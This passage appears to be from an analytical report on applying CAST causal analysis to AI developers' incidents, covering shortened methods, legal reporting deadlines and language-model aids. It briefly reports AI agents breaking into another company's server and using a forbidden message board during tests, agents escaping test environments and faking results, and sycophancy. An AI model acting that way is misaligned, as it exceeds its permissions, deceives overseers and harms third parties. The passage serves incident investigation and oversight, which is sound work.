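Few people know CAST well, and AI companies have many incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The rough estimate given earlier for an incident with a dozen controllers starts at 50 hours. At that rate, even 10,000 analyses would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 people working for a year. No company could staff this, and most of the incidents probably don't warrant it.

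A shortage of specialists is a much weaker reason for not using CAST on the few worst incidents than on the rest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and worked with METR and Redwood Research. It could have added a CAST analyst to that group if someone had suggested it.

The lack of a rule explains more of why CAST is rare. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. If companies do not have to disclose incidents in a standard way, they are even less likely to have to analyse them in a standard way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that incidents deserve attention because severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable over time, according to normal accident theory, and because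 audits before release may not prevent every incident.

A reporting rule would not necessarily lead to better analysis. A company could meet a reporting deadline with a timeline and a root cause, much like those in OpenAI's outage write-ups. Google also used CAST without being required to. The lack of a rule leaves developers free to ignore the method, but it does not explain why nearly all of them do.

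### Findings about management and findings in court

Senior managers usually commission the investigation that would have to examine them. Safety practitioners in other industries have described colleagues who avoid examining their own management chain. The emptiest rows of the table are consistent with AI developers doing the same.

Those rows can be read less suspiciously. A postmortem on an engineering blog is mostly for customers who want to know whether the product works again, and they may not care which executive approved a setting. The companies have also published embarrassing admissions about their own organizations. Anthropic called its own product decision the wrong trade-off, and OpenAI admitted that it had overridden its testers in 2025 and escalated warnings badly in 2026. But these admissions don't identify who made the decisions or what pressure they were under.

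How the Hugging Face review was set up is a better reason for concern. A spokesperson said the Safety and Security Committee of the company's board was overseeing the work, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Board oversight is normal and probably gave the investigators more authority. But the committee would also appear on a CAST control structure, as one of the bodies meant to keep the company's research safe. An analyst working under the committee would have to ask what it had known about safeguards for internal tests, which is awkward without some independence.

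Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious about CAST, because a CAST report puts senior people's decisions and beliefs in writing. For example, the imaginary analyst B found that OpenAI had a commercial reason to trust a flattering test result. That finding would help a safety team, but it would also help a lawyer suing the company.

OpenAI has reason to think about this because it faces state inquiries and lawsuits. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company asking for more details about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out, CyberScoop reported. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it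 was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

These cases provide context but do not prove a motive. Most of the states' complaints concern harm to users, not the Hugging Face incident. The GPT-4o account and Anthropic's first postmortem were also published before any of the 2026 suits. Anthropic's accounts include less about senior people than OpenAI's do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if lawsuits against OpenAI were the main reason for the silence about management.

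Lawyers did take part, according to OpenAI's report, which describes CrowdStrike as among the experts "retained to assist counsel". In the United States, a company can sometimes keep such experts' work confidential in court. Because companies often use this arrangement after a security breach, it is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. It also suggests that legal risk better explains why a company would not publish a CAST analysis than why it would not do one, since the company could commission the analysis through its lawyers. However, the engineers who most need the findings might then receive only a summary.

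Habit, quick repairs and the lack of a rule seem enough to explain why developers do not use CAST on ordinary faults. These reasons are less convincing for an incident as serious as the Hugging Face one, where reluctance to examine management, or to put the results in writing, could have mattered more. Public documents are not enough to settle this, but accounts from former employees or court records might be.

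### Embedded evaluators and audits

Some recent changes could make organizational analysis easier. METR has called for companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

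METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

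Access like this could remove one of the main obstacles to CAST. An outsider who can read internal messages and talk to staff could find out why the on-call team let a run continue, and would have less to fear from the answer than a junior employee. But these organizations mostly study models, and the access they request is suited to that. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, similarly proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses. This would help investigators analyse the lower part of a control structure, but for the upper part they would also need minutes, approval records and interviews with executives, which an agreed scope could easily exclude.

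Audits might reach higher levels of management. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could reasonably ask how a company investigated its worst incident of the year and whether the investigators interviewed anyone who could have stopped it. No public description of the Illinois law or of the evaluators' agreements mentions a requirement to use CAST. A company could satisfy the law and the agreements with a well-written root cause analysis, unless an evaluator or auditor decides that this is not enough.

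## Shortened CAST for fast release cycles

A developer that updates its models every few weeks could rarely finish a full CAST analysis before the next release. A shorter version would be easier to fit between releases, but it is only worth doing if it still finds organizational causes. Google has described how it shortened STPA, and some of its choices would suit CAST better than others.

### How Google adapted STPA

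In Google's podcast episode on STPA, Jeffrey Snover, a distinguished engineer at the company, calls the method's originators at MIT "sort of absolutists". Designers of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers have to deal with every hazard they find, but Snover thinks commercial software needs something more practical.

Google's engineers rarely finish an analysis. Theo Klein estimates that they usually do about 20% of one, mostly because they have already found so much by then. When choosing fixes, they consider how many ways a loss could happen and how much effort it would take to prevent, rather than estimating its probability, which is hard without many past cases. Klein and colleagues plot possible fixes on a chart of effort against impact, with corners labelled "quick wins", "big projects", "fill-in jobs" and "thankless tasks".

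The engineers found the seven flaws in the road closure system by examining about a fifth of its control structure. If flaws were spread evenly, the other four-fifths would contain 28 more. The real number is probably lower, since the engineers presumably started where they expected trouble. If all five engineers attended the first session, finding its three flaws took 7.5 person-hours, and finding the other four and making all the repairs took 19.5. Stopping early is reasonable in a design review like this, because each flaw found is useful even if others remain, and testing may catch some of the rest.

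The same stopping rule would work badly in CAST. CAST moves upward from the equipment, so an analyst who stops a fifth of the way through has probably examined only the software and the engineers closest to it. CAST's supporters also criticize root cause analysis for stopping once there is enough to fix. Ranking fixes by effort creates a similar problem. A one-day code change looks like a quick win, while giving testers the authority to delay a launch could take months of negotiation and be classed among the thankless tasks.

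The road closure trial cannot show whether a shortened CAST still produces organizational findings. The highest controller in Klein and colleagues' diagram is the engineering team, so the analysis could not have found anything about managers. Hulme and colleagues' one-hour CAST exercises cannot show this either, because participants received a list that already included organizational factors and so could not overlook them.

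### What each cut costs

The table shows the estimated time saved for an incident with 12 controllers. The hours are assumptions chosen to fit the rough range given earlier for a full analysis. Each controller takes six person-hours: four to answer CAST's four questions and two for a one-hour interview that occupies two people.

| CAST step | How to shorten it | Hours saved | Finding most at risk |
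|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, hazards and constraints | Reuse a standing list | 3 of 4 | A kind of harm nobody has listed yet |
| Events and questions | Start from the postmortem's timeline | 8 of 12 | Decisions made long before the fault |
| Control structure | Update an existing diagram | 13 of 16 | Informal or recently changed authority |
| Technical failures and interactions | Take them from the postmortem | 14 of 20 | Bad interactions between working parts |
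| Each controller's duties, actions, beliefs and context | Examine five controllers | 42 of 72 | Why managers' decisions made sense to them |
| Systemic factors | Check a list of common ones | 12 of 16 | A pressure that several teams shared |
| Recommendations and review | Limit the number, brief one manager | 12 of 20 | Changes that several departments must agree on |
| Total | | 104 of 160 | |

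Shortened CAST takes 56 hours, about a third of the time a full analysis takes. Some of the difference isn't a real saving, because engineers have already spent time on the timeline and the technical faults for their postmortem. Examining fewer controllers saves the most time, but it also removes the most from the analysis.

A shortened CAST is most likely to miss organizational causes because the evidence for them, mainly interviews with managers and messages from other departments, takes the longest to collect. The engineering team cannot supply this evidence, since its members usually know what a manager decided but not what the manager had heard or what pressure they were under. At Moerdijk, the operators on that shift could have explained their heating rate within a day, but not why Shell thought ethylbenzene was inert.

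Readers may not notice when a shortened analysis leaves out management, because a report with five technical findings and none about management looks the same whether the managers did nothing wrong or nobody interviewed them. Analysts can reduce this risk by booking interviews with senior managers on the first day, before they know exactly what to ask, and by listing every controller they did not examine.

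### Full analysis for only a few incidents

A company can keep the full method and use it less often. Entropic Thoughts argues for this on the grounds that a deep analysis of one accident reveals factors common to many others, while a shallow one tends to cover up symptoms. At the rate assumed above, two full analyses a quarter would take 320 hours, compared with 3,200 for twenty.

Choosing only the most harmful incidents for analysis can miss minor ones that reveal the same weakness earlier. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face. Analysts could have started examining that alert while there was still time to prevent the break-in, but it would have ranked low by the harm done so far.

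Better triggers would include a warning that somebody overruled, a fault that crossed several teams, and a repeat of something the company had promised to fix. Managers should agree on these triggers before an incident happens, because otherwise they can exclude the incidents closest to their own decisions. Analyzing one randomly chosen incident each quarter as well would show whether the triggers are missing anything.

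### Fewer controllers

Examining fewer controllers makes systemic factors harder to see, because an analyst recognizes them by finding the same problem in several places. Suppose a factor affected three of the 12 controllers. An analyst who examined five at random would have only a 36% chance of including at least two of them. If the factor affected six controllers, the chance would be 88%. A short analysis can still find a factor that affects people across the company, but it will often miss one that affects only a few teams.

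Analysts can do better than random choice by including some controllers from every level. For the GPT-4o update, the five could have been the training team, the evaluators, those who approved the launch, the product managers and senior management. This choice would have kept the finding that return rates gave the company a commercial reason to trust the test results, which an analyst would have missed by putting the same effort into five groups of engineers.

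In its worked example, Entropic Thoughts excludes the customer's systems because it does not expect the customer to be able to improve them. The exclusion is sensible for a customer's software, and Entropic Thoughts records it openly. But an engineer could use the same reasoning to leave senior managers out of an analysis, because the engineer does not expect them to change either.

### CAST questions in the ordinary postmortem

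The design that takes the least effort adds a few questions to the form that engineers already fill in. Klein and colleagues ask suitable questions in their STPA training, which uses the example of a faulty release that nobody rolls back. They ask who decides to roll back, how that person decides, which signals they look at and how they interpret them, and whether anyone with more authority ever orders a rollback.

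One of the example answers is that developers and reliability engineers share on-call duty and each group expects the other to respond. A team could find this organizational cause by asking a single question. Because this is a teaching example, it does not show how often real teams would give such an answer.

Further questions could come from Entropic Thoughts' list of circumstances that accident reports commonly omit, including pressure to work faster, competing requests from colleagues, broken tools, lack of sleep and fear of doing something unusual. Snover would probably add a question about the system's purpose. He says Google's analyses often find broken feedback, and the next most common problem is that people fall silent when asked what the system's goal is.

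Answering five or six such questions might add two hours to a postmortem. The main weakness is that the team describes itself and can only guess about the people above it. A company could require at least one answer from someone outside the team. Engineers may also start filling in the form without much thought.

Even brief answers become more useful when there are many to compare. If eight of 20 postmortems mention unclear ownership, that is good evidence of a systemic factor, which no single postmortem could establish. But someone has to read all 20 together, and companies don't normally assign that job to anyone as part of their postmortem process.

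### A standing control structure

A company can also draw its control structure before an incident and update it at each release. At the rates assumed above, drawing a 12-controller diagram takes 16 hours. If the company releases every three weeks and each update takes an hour, updates would add about 17 hours a year. The diagram saves 13 hours per incident, so by the third incident in the first year it would have saved more time than it took. A diagram of the whole company would take more time.

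Some developers already have much of the upper half of the control structure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists roles that signatories can assign, including a board committee that oversees the most serious risks, executives who own those risks, a separate executive who monitors them, and someone who provides assurance, such as the head of internal audit. Signatories also record key decisions about these risks. An analyst could draw the roles as boxes and use the records as evidence of what each person knew.

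People may trust a diagram that has gone out of date, as Google's data diagrams often had. A diagram can also show the official channels correctly and still mislead. OpenAI presumably had some route for passing warnings to the leaders of incident response, but the warnings about the message board did not reach them. After each incident, the analyst should check whether information travelled along each relevant arrow. Software can help update the diagram, but this check requires asking people.

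The most sensible combination is probably a standing diagram, a few extra questions in every postmortem, and a full analysis of two or three incidents a quarter. The diagram and questions take little effort, and the full analyses keep the interviews that a short version tends to drop. If a company can make only one change, the extra questions are the easiest to add, but on their own they are the least likely to reveal anything about senior management.

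### Legal deadlines

New reporting laws do not require a company to finish a causal analysis in a few days. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, but the statutory period starts at discovery, so a company that takes weeks to notice an incident still has 15 days to report it.

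From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The European Union has separate rules for models and for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the AI Act (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according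 to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

*Article 73* of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in employment or critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Usual limit for the first report | Shorter limits | Explanation of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
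| EU Code of Practice | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Chain of events first, root cause analysis later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Investigation follows the report |

Article 73's start date is unclear. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for some of those products. Both readings have some basis, because the amending regulation on artificialintelligenceact.eu postpones the rules that classify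 systems as high-risk but does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

Many incidents do not trigger any of these deadlines. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the events covered in California, including a loss of control that injures someone or causes major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A chatbot that flatters users or a fault that makes answers worse would probably not count. For such incidents, the next release date limits the time for analysis more than the law does.

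A company files a first report so that an authority knows what happened and can respond. In California and New York, the report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the company was using the model internally. The company can amend it later. A causal analysis is a separate document that explains why the incident happened and what the organization should change. A company that tries to combine the two will either report late or commit itself to a theory it has not checked.

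There is also a legal reason to keep theories about managers out of the first report. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests, but New York's office has to consider passing them to the attorney general.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a causal analysis. Signatories must include a root cause analysis in their final report, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that produced them, and any safeguards that failed. A company could meet this requirement without interviewing a manager, but the wording also permits a CAST analysis.

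### An example schedule

Suppose that in early 2027 an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test, and the incident counts under the rules in California, New York and the EU. The developer releases an update every 21 days and has just released one. It resolves the incident on day 20, so its final EU report is due on day 80. As assumed earlier, the short analysis takes 56 hours and the full one takes 160. The full analysis builds on the short one.

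| Days since the company became aware | Work | People | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Save the evidence, book senior interviews, report to New York and California | Engineer, incident manager, lawyer | 24 |
| 4–5 | Send the first EU report | The same three | 8 |
| 4–14 | Short CAST analysis of five controllers | CAST analyst, engineer, five interviewees | 56 |
| 15–60 | Extend it to all 12 controllers, complete the systemic factors and recommendations | CAST analyst, engineer, seven more interviewees | 104 |
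| 61–80 | Send the final EU report | CAST analyst, lawyer | 8 |
| Total | | | 200 |

The short analysis is ready a week before the next release, due on day 21. It is mainly meant to help managers decide whether that release, or any paused testing, can safely go ahead. The full analysis arrives after two more releases, too late for those decisions, but the company can still use it to change who has the authority to stop a test, or how warnings reach senior staff, before the release on day 63.

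The short version of CAST takes the analyst and the engineer about 25 hours each, spread over roughly eight working days. The full version then takes a total of about 16 hours a week across everyone involved. If an executive cannot meet the analyst until day 20, the short analysis should still go out on time, with a note that nobody has yet asked the executive why they approved the test.

A developer must save the evidence before making any repair, because a rollback can destroy the state that an analyst needs to examine. Article 73 partly addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring a company to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A developer outside its scope would still be wise to copy the logs, settings and internal messages first.

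If the company had not resolved the incident by day 33, it would have to send the EU an update, then another at least every four weeks. It could add causes to these updates as the analysts confirm them.

### A test for lost systemic findings

A company could measure what a short analysis loses by having three teams investigate each incident separately, two with full CAST and one with the short version. Analysts disagree even when they have plenty of time, so without a second full analysis the company would blame the short format for differences that any two teams would have produced.

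Suppose the second full team finds 60% of the systemic factors that the first one found, and the team using the short format finds 45%. The short format then missed 15 percentage points, or a quarter of what the second full team found. Someone who compared the short analysis only with the first full one would wrongly attribute the whole 55% gap to shortening.

The teams should have similar experience and draw lots for which format each will use. Each should collect its own evidence, because the test also has to measure how teams choose whom to interview. Some managers will therefore answer the same questions three times and may give smoother answers by the third. Changing the order of the teams from one incident to the next would spread this effect evenly.

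Blind scoring takes some preparation because a 60-page analysis is easy to tell from a six-page one. An editor would rewrite every finding as a sentence or two in the same style and remove the team's name. Assessors who had worked on none of the analyses would then decide which findings were systemic and which matched. They should agree beforehand on rules for merging similar findings. They should also score technical findings separately and check whether the evidence supports each finding, so that a team cannot score well by listing every possible cause.

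A test on ten incidents would be too small. With six systemic factors each, they would give 60 factors and a standard error of about nine points on the difference, so a 15-point gap could easily be chance. Twenty incidents would reduce the standard error to about six points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because factors from the same incident are correlated.

Twenty incidents would take about 7,500 hours of analysis, or roughly four people's work for a year. That is a lot for one company's safety team but manageable for several developers together. A company that had already completed some full analyses could start with less work by having new teams do short analyses of the same incidents, which would take 56 hours each. It would then need a second full analysis of at least a few of those incidents to estimate how much of the difference between the short and full analyses came from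 the format.

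## Software and language models as aids to CAST

A company can also try to save time without skipping steps by giving some of the work to software. Diagram and traceability programs help analysts draw the control structure and link recommendations to findings. Sentence templates help them describe unsafe actions and their causes consistently. Language models can draft material for any step, or a whole analysis. Most published tests of these tools concern STPA, so the results apply only partly to CAST.

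### Diagrams and links

Analysts often keep an STPA in Word or Excel, which don't flag recommendations that no longer match any finding. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python library that stores each loss, hazard and unsafe action with its links, such as a list of the losses each hazard could cause. The library can also read control structures from draw.io, a free diagram program, and engineers can track changes to the analysis as they track changes to code.

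In CAST, similar links could connect a recommendation to an unsafe action, and that action to the interview or log that supports it. Software could then list every recommendation without evidence and every controller without feedback. This would help reviewers decide which findings to trust in the last steps of an analysis.

Links could also help a company maintain a standing control structure. Canny (2026), in *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA*, suggests using them to measure how much of an analysis a design change affects. If a company changed who approves launches, for instance, the software could flag every finding that depended on the old arrangement. Canny's example is fictional, and Canny, who works for the software company MathWorks, says the company is still at an early stage with STPA.

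Tools made for CAST are harder to find. The *Book of abstracts and presentations* from a 2024 European conference on STAMP lists a talk on STPA and CAST tools for agile software teams, in a session otherwise mostly about STPA.

### Templates for describing causes

STPA has long used a fixed sentence format for unsafe actions that names the controller, the action and the context, as in "the computer provides the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) extends this approach to identifying causes, which practitioners had found much less systematic. The analyst builds four scenarios for each unsafe action, according to where in the control loop the problem starts.

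The table applies them to a possible unsafe action in the Hugging Face incident: staff do not stop a test run while the models are using a forbidden message board.

| Where the trouble starts | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller had correct information but did not act | Staff knew about the message board and let the run continue |
| Feedback | The information did not show the true situation | Nobody told staff about the message board |
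| Control path | The controller acted, but the action did not reach the process | Staff ordered a stop, but the order never reached the test system |
| Process | The action reached the process, which did not respond | The test system received the order and kept running |

An STPA analyst considers all four, while a CAST analyst has to establish which of them happened. The on-call staff in June seem to fit the first row and the incident response leaders the second, so the two groups need different remedies.

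Thomas has analysts look for solutions to these broad scenarios before adding detail. To refine a scenario, they can ask people who know the system, which took under 15 minutes for one set of causes in a real project. They can also work through a general model of a controller, which covers its responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, interpretation of inputs and operating mode. CAST analysts ask similar questions about each controller, so this controller model would probably be most useful in that step.

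Thomas lists 14 applications between 2016 and 2024, in fields including nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software. In every one, the method found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. He also reports that results became more consistent and depended less on who did the analysis. Software can automate part of the work, since the four sentences follow mechanically from the wording of the unsafe action. He lists two disadvantages: the method has more rules, and it takes longer to teach and learn. He is unsure whether it takes longer to use, although it was faster in some cases.

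The applications are better evidence of thoroughness than of repeatability. To test repeatability, two people would have to analyse the same system separately. Six of the 14 applications are MIT theses, and Thomas wrote or co-wrote at least four of the others. A template could also raise an overlap score just by making analysts' wording more alike.

Analysts can also fill in a template correctly without doing the analysis. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA project that had run for years with a talented team of engineers. The auditors scored it against a 70-item checklist based on an industry standard for STPA. Fifty-seven items scored zero, ten showed partial work, and one was mostly complete. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal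 training and no plan for reviews. In fairness to the team, the standard came out only in March 2025.

### Trials of language models

Early results were poor. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) needed 22 rounds of correction and about two hours to get two acceptable hazards for a satellite, which someone who has learned STPA can produce in 10 to 20 minutes. Models have improved enormously since then, so his timing is out of date. His warning that the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to someone without STPA training is still relevant.

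The most relevant later trial is in *Air Accident Analysis with AI* (Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior, 2025), because it used CAST. It examined the 1990 accident on British Airways flight 5390, when a cockpit windscreen blew out after maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. The table compares this trial with the STPA trial by Raeisdanaei and colleagues.

| | Fowler and colleagues | Raeisdanaei and colleagues |
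|---|---|---|
| Method and case | CAST, flight 5390 | STPA, mainly aircraft wheel brakes |
| Model | ChatGPT 3.5 | GPT-4o |
| Input | Prompts that followed the steps of CAST | A control structure, losses, hazards and examples supplied by people |
| Standard | Official accident report and the researchers' own analysis | Annotators who knew STPA, and links in the STPA handbook |
| Expert findings recovered | Not measured | All the handbook's links between hazards and losses; not measured for causes |
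| Errors and additions | Wrong part number, air traffic control placed under the crew | 5 of 50 unsafe actions incorrect, 9 links that the handbook lacks |
| Time saved | Not measured | Not measured |

In the CAST trial, the researchers divided the analysis into nine prompts. They accepted the model's answer unchanged for one, supplemented it for seven, and drew the final control structure themselves. The model's first control structure covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. It added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority after the researchers asked for them. The researchers therefore had to know which organizations were missing, and a beginner might have accepted the first version.

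The answer they accepted unchanged was a list of 13 safety constraints, including periodic refresher training and second-person checks of critical components. These measures are sensible, but most are not constraints in Leveson's sense. A constraint would be that the windscreen must stay attached in flight, and refresher training is one possible way to enforce it. An analyst who starts with remedies may never ask whether the staff lacked training.

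The STPA trial scored higher, but its task was easier because people had already drawn the control structure. Annotators judged 39 of 50 unsafe actions (78%) and 49 of 50 scenarios (98%) both correct and useful. The scenario score is too high because the prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data, and annotators marked all 22 scenarios about these hazards as useful. Without those 22, the score would fall to 27 out of 50, or 54%.

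At least one of the nine extra links corrects an omission in the handbook, which does not link unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to injury of a non-patient. However, the handbook is public and could have been in the model's training data.

Neither trial measured the share of expert-identified causes that the model would have found. This is the most important figure for CAST, because a list of 50 correct findings about engineers can still include none about managers.

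In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini perform STPA and FRAM alone. Both models failed to use systems thinking, and neither followed up properly on its own earlier answers. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports similar problems with HAZOP, an older method for finding hazards in process plants. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, and the suggested safeguards were heavily biased towards procedures. The constraints for flight 5390 had the same bias. This bias matters for CAST because companies like Shell at Moerdijk often have a procedure already, and it is more useful to ask why nobody followed it.

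Newer models would probably do much better on all these tasks, but none of these trials shows how well they would identify systemic factors. Identifying those factors means picking out a few important patterns from dozens of findings, and this step still needs a person until somebody tests a model on it.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A model can easily agree with itself more often than the analysts in Hulme and colleagues' workshops agreed with each other, but this consistency is little evidence of accuracy. If the user fixes the model's random settings, a second run is close to a copy of the first. Even if the settings vary, the runs share the same training, prompt and documents, so they often share mistakes. For example, a model given only OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update could conclude in all ten of ten runs that nobody had discussed sycophancy before the release, although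 three employees said that people had.

Voting among runs helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose each of three runs has a 20% chance of getting a particular fact wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three runs always make the same error, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and those wrong votes will be unanimous. Models from different companies may make more varied mistakes, but they cannot correct an omission in the report they were all given.

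Agreement is also hard to measure. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, present an STPA tool that compares analyses by several language models. An early version matched items by their labels and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The later version removes common words such as "the" and calculates:

Similarity = words that both items contain / distinct words in either item

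It matches two items if the share of their distinct words that appear in both is above 0.4. This rule can produce both false matches and missed matches, as two invented pairs show. "Manager saw test warning" and "manager missed test warning" contradict each other, but they match at 0.6 because they share three of five distinct words. "Release manager approves launch despite doubts" and "executive approves launch despite warnings" could describe the same decision, but they do not match because they share only three of eight, or 0.38.

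When Tetteh and colleagues used a second method that compares meaning, the match rate for most kinds of item was 43 to 61 percentage points higher. They regard the higher rates as upper bounds. As with the Sewol analyses, much of the apparent agreement depends on the matching rule.

The tool has features that CAST software could copy. It records the model version, settings and a digital fingerprint of each prompt and answer, so an investigator can later check how a draft was produced. It also blocks the final report if automatic checks find problems such as vague wording or unverified safety standards, unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. Tetteh and colleagues included these checks because language models sometimes cite standards that do not apply or do not exist. They also report that one of their striking early results disappeared when they repeated the experiment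 under fixed settings.

For every control action, the tool creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This suits STPA, where any plausible danger is worth considering, but it would be risky in CAST, because a similar slot for what a manager believed would make the model more likely to invent an answer.

### Beliefs that the report leaves out

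An incident report rarely explains why a manager's decision made sense at the time. A language model that reads only the report can still write a convincing explanation, because its training data contains many accounts of managers under pressure. For the June alert at OpenAI, it might write that the on-call staff expected odd behaviour from a hacking test. This guess is worth asking about in an interview, but if the analyst copies it into a CAST table unchecked, readers will mistake it for a finding.

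The trial on flight 5390 did not test this ability. The model correctly named factors such as fatigue, poor lighting and heavy workloads, but the official report had covered them decades earlier. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the model on an investigation with open questions. They think human experts with specialized tools are still better at examining how people perceived events and made decisions.

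A developer could give a model internal messages, meeting minutes and approval records as well as the report. The model might then find within minutes that an executive had received a warning two days before a launch. This would be valuable evidence of what the executive could have known. But the executive may not have read the warning, or may have thought another team was dealing with it, so somebody would have to ask them.

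### Google's agents for incident work

Google already uses AI agents to investigate incidents, mainly to restore service quickly. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes several. One uses logs, alerts, written procedures and similar past incidents to give the engineer on call a likely cause and suggest how to check it. In controlled comparisons, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Another, which assembles a dashboard for each incident, reduced that time by about 44% for the incidents it supports. A third, AI Operator, has run on thousands of incidents. It carries out repairs itself for minor incidents and asks for human approval in critical operations.

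These are much better measurements than any published for CAST, partly because the task is easier to score. Google counts a proposed repair as correct only if it exactly matches the verified answer, including the program and version. No comparable verified answer exists for why a team trusted an inadequate test. The agents look for causes such as a faulty release or a failing dependency, while a CAST analyst would also ask who approved the release, what they knew, and whether other teams were under the same pressure.

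Faster repair could reduce the incentive to ask those questions, but it could also give engineers more time for them. The published figures do not show which effect is larger.

Some of Google's tools could help directly with CAST's early steps. One reconstructs what responders did from chats, notes and typed commands, including the explanations they considered. This would save an analyst much of the work of building a timeline, and it preserves some of what responders believed before hindsight changed their memories. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser on the same work, adds that agents draft postmortems and extract lessons from past incidents. A CAST analyst could search those lessons for factors that recur across teams. However, the records mostly cover people who responded to an incident, so they may omit decisions managers made months earlier.

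The agents will also become controllers in future CAST analyses. When AI Operator makes an outage worse, the analyst will have to explain the agent's decision too. Google stores a trace of every run, so the agent's process model may be easier to reconstruct than a senior manager's.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using models to search, draft and challenge, while analysts set the boundary, conduct interviews and decide what matters. The table divides the work by step.

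| CAST step | Model or software | Analyst | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, hazards and constraints | Suggests a list | Removes remedies and component faults | One CAST trial with an old model |
| Events and questions | Builds a timeline, suggests questions | Checks sources, chooses what to pursue | Drafting in the same trial; Google uses a timeline tool, but not for CAST |
| Control structure | Draws the diagram, suggests missing controllers | Sets the boundary, confirms links with staff | The same CAST trial, with serious errors |
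| Each controller | Finds documents, drafts interview questions | Interviews people, records their beliefs | Drafting from public facts only |
| Systemic factors | Searches for repeated problems | Decides which are important | Drafting in the CAST trial, without an accuracy score |
| Recommendations | Links each one to findings and evidence | Chooses them and gets agreement | Drafting in the CAST trial; links between hazards and losses in STPA |

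The analyst should sketch the control structure before seeing the language model's version, because a tidy diagram is easy to accept. The model's version can serve as a low-effort second draft for comparison, which may be enough for incidents that don't justify a second analyst. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* proposes a similar workflow for STPA. The model generates candidates, people analyse an explicit control structure, and the model is then used to check for omissions. People record generated text separately from verified conclusions. The paper includes a worked example about a smoke alarm but doesn't test the workflow.

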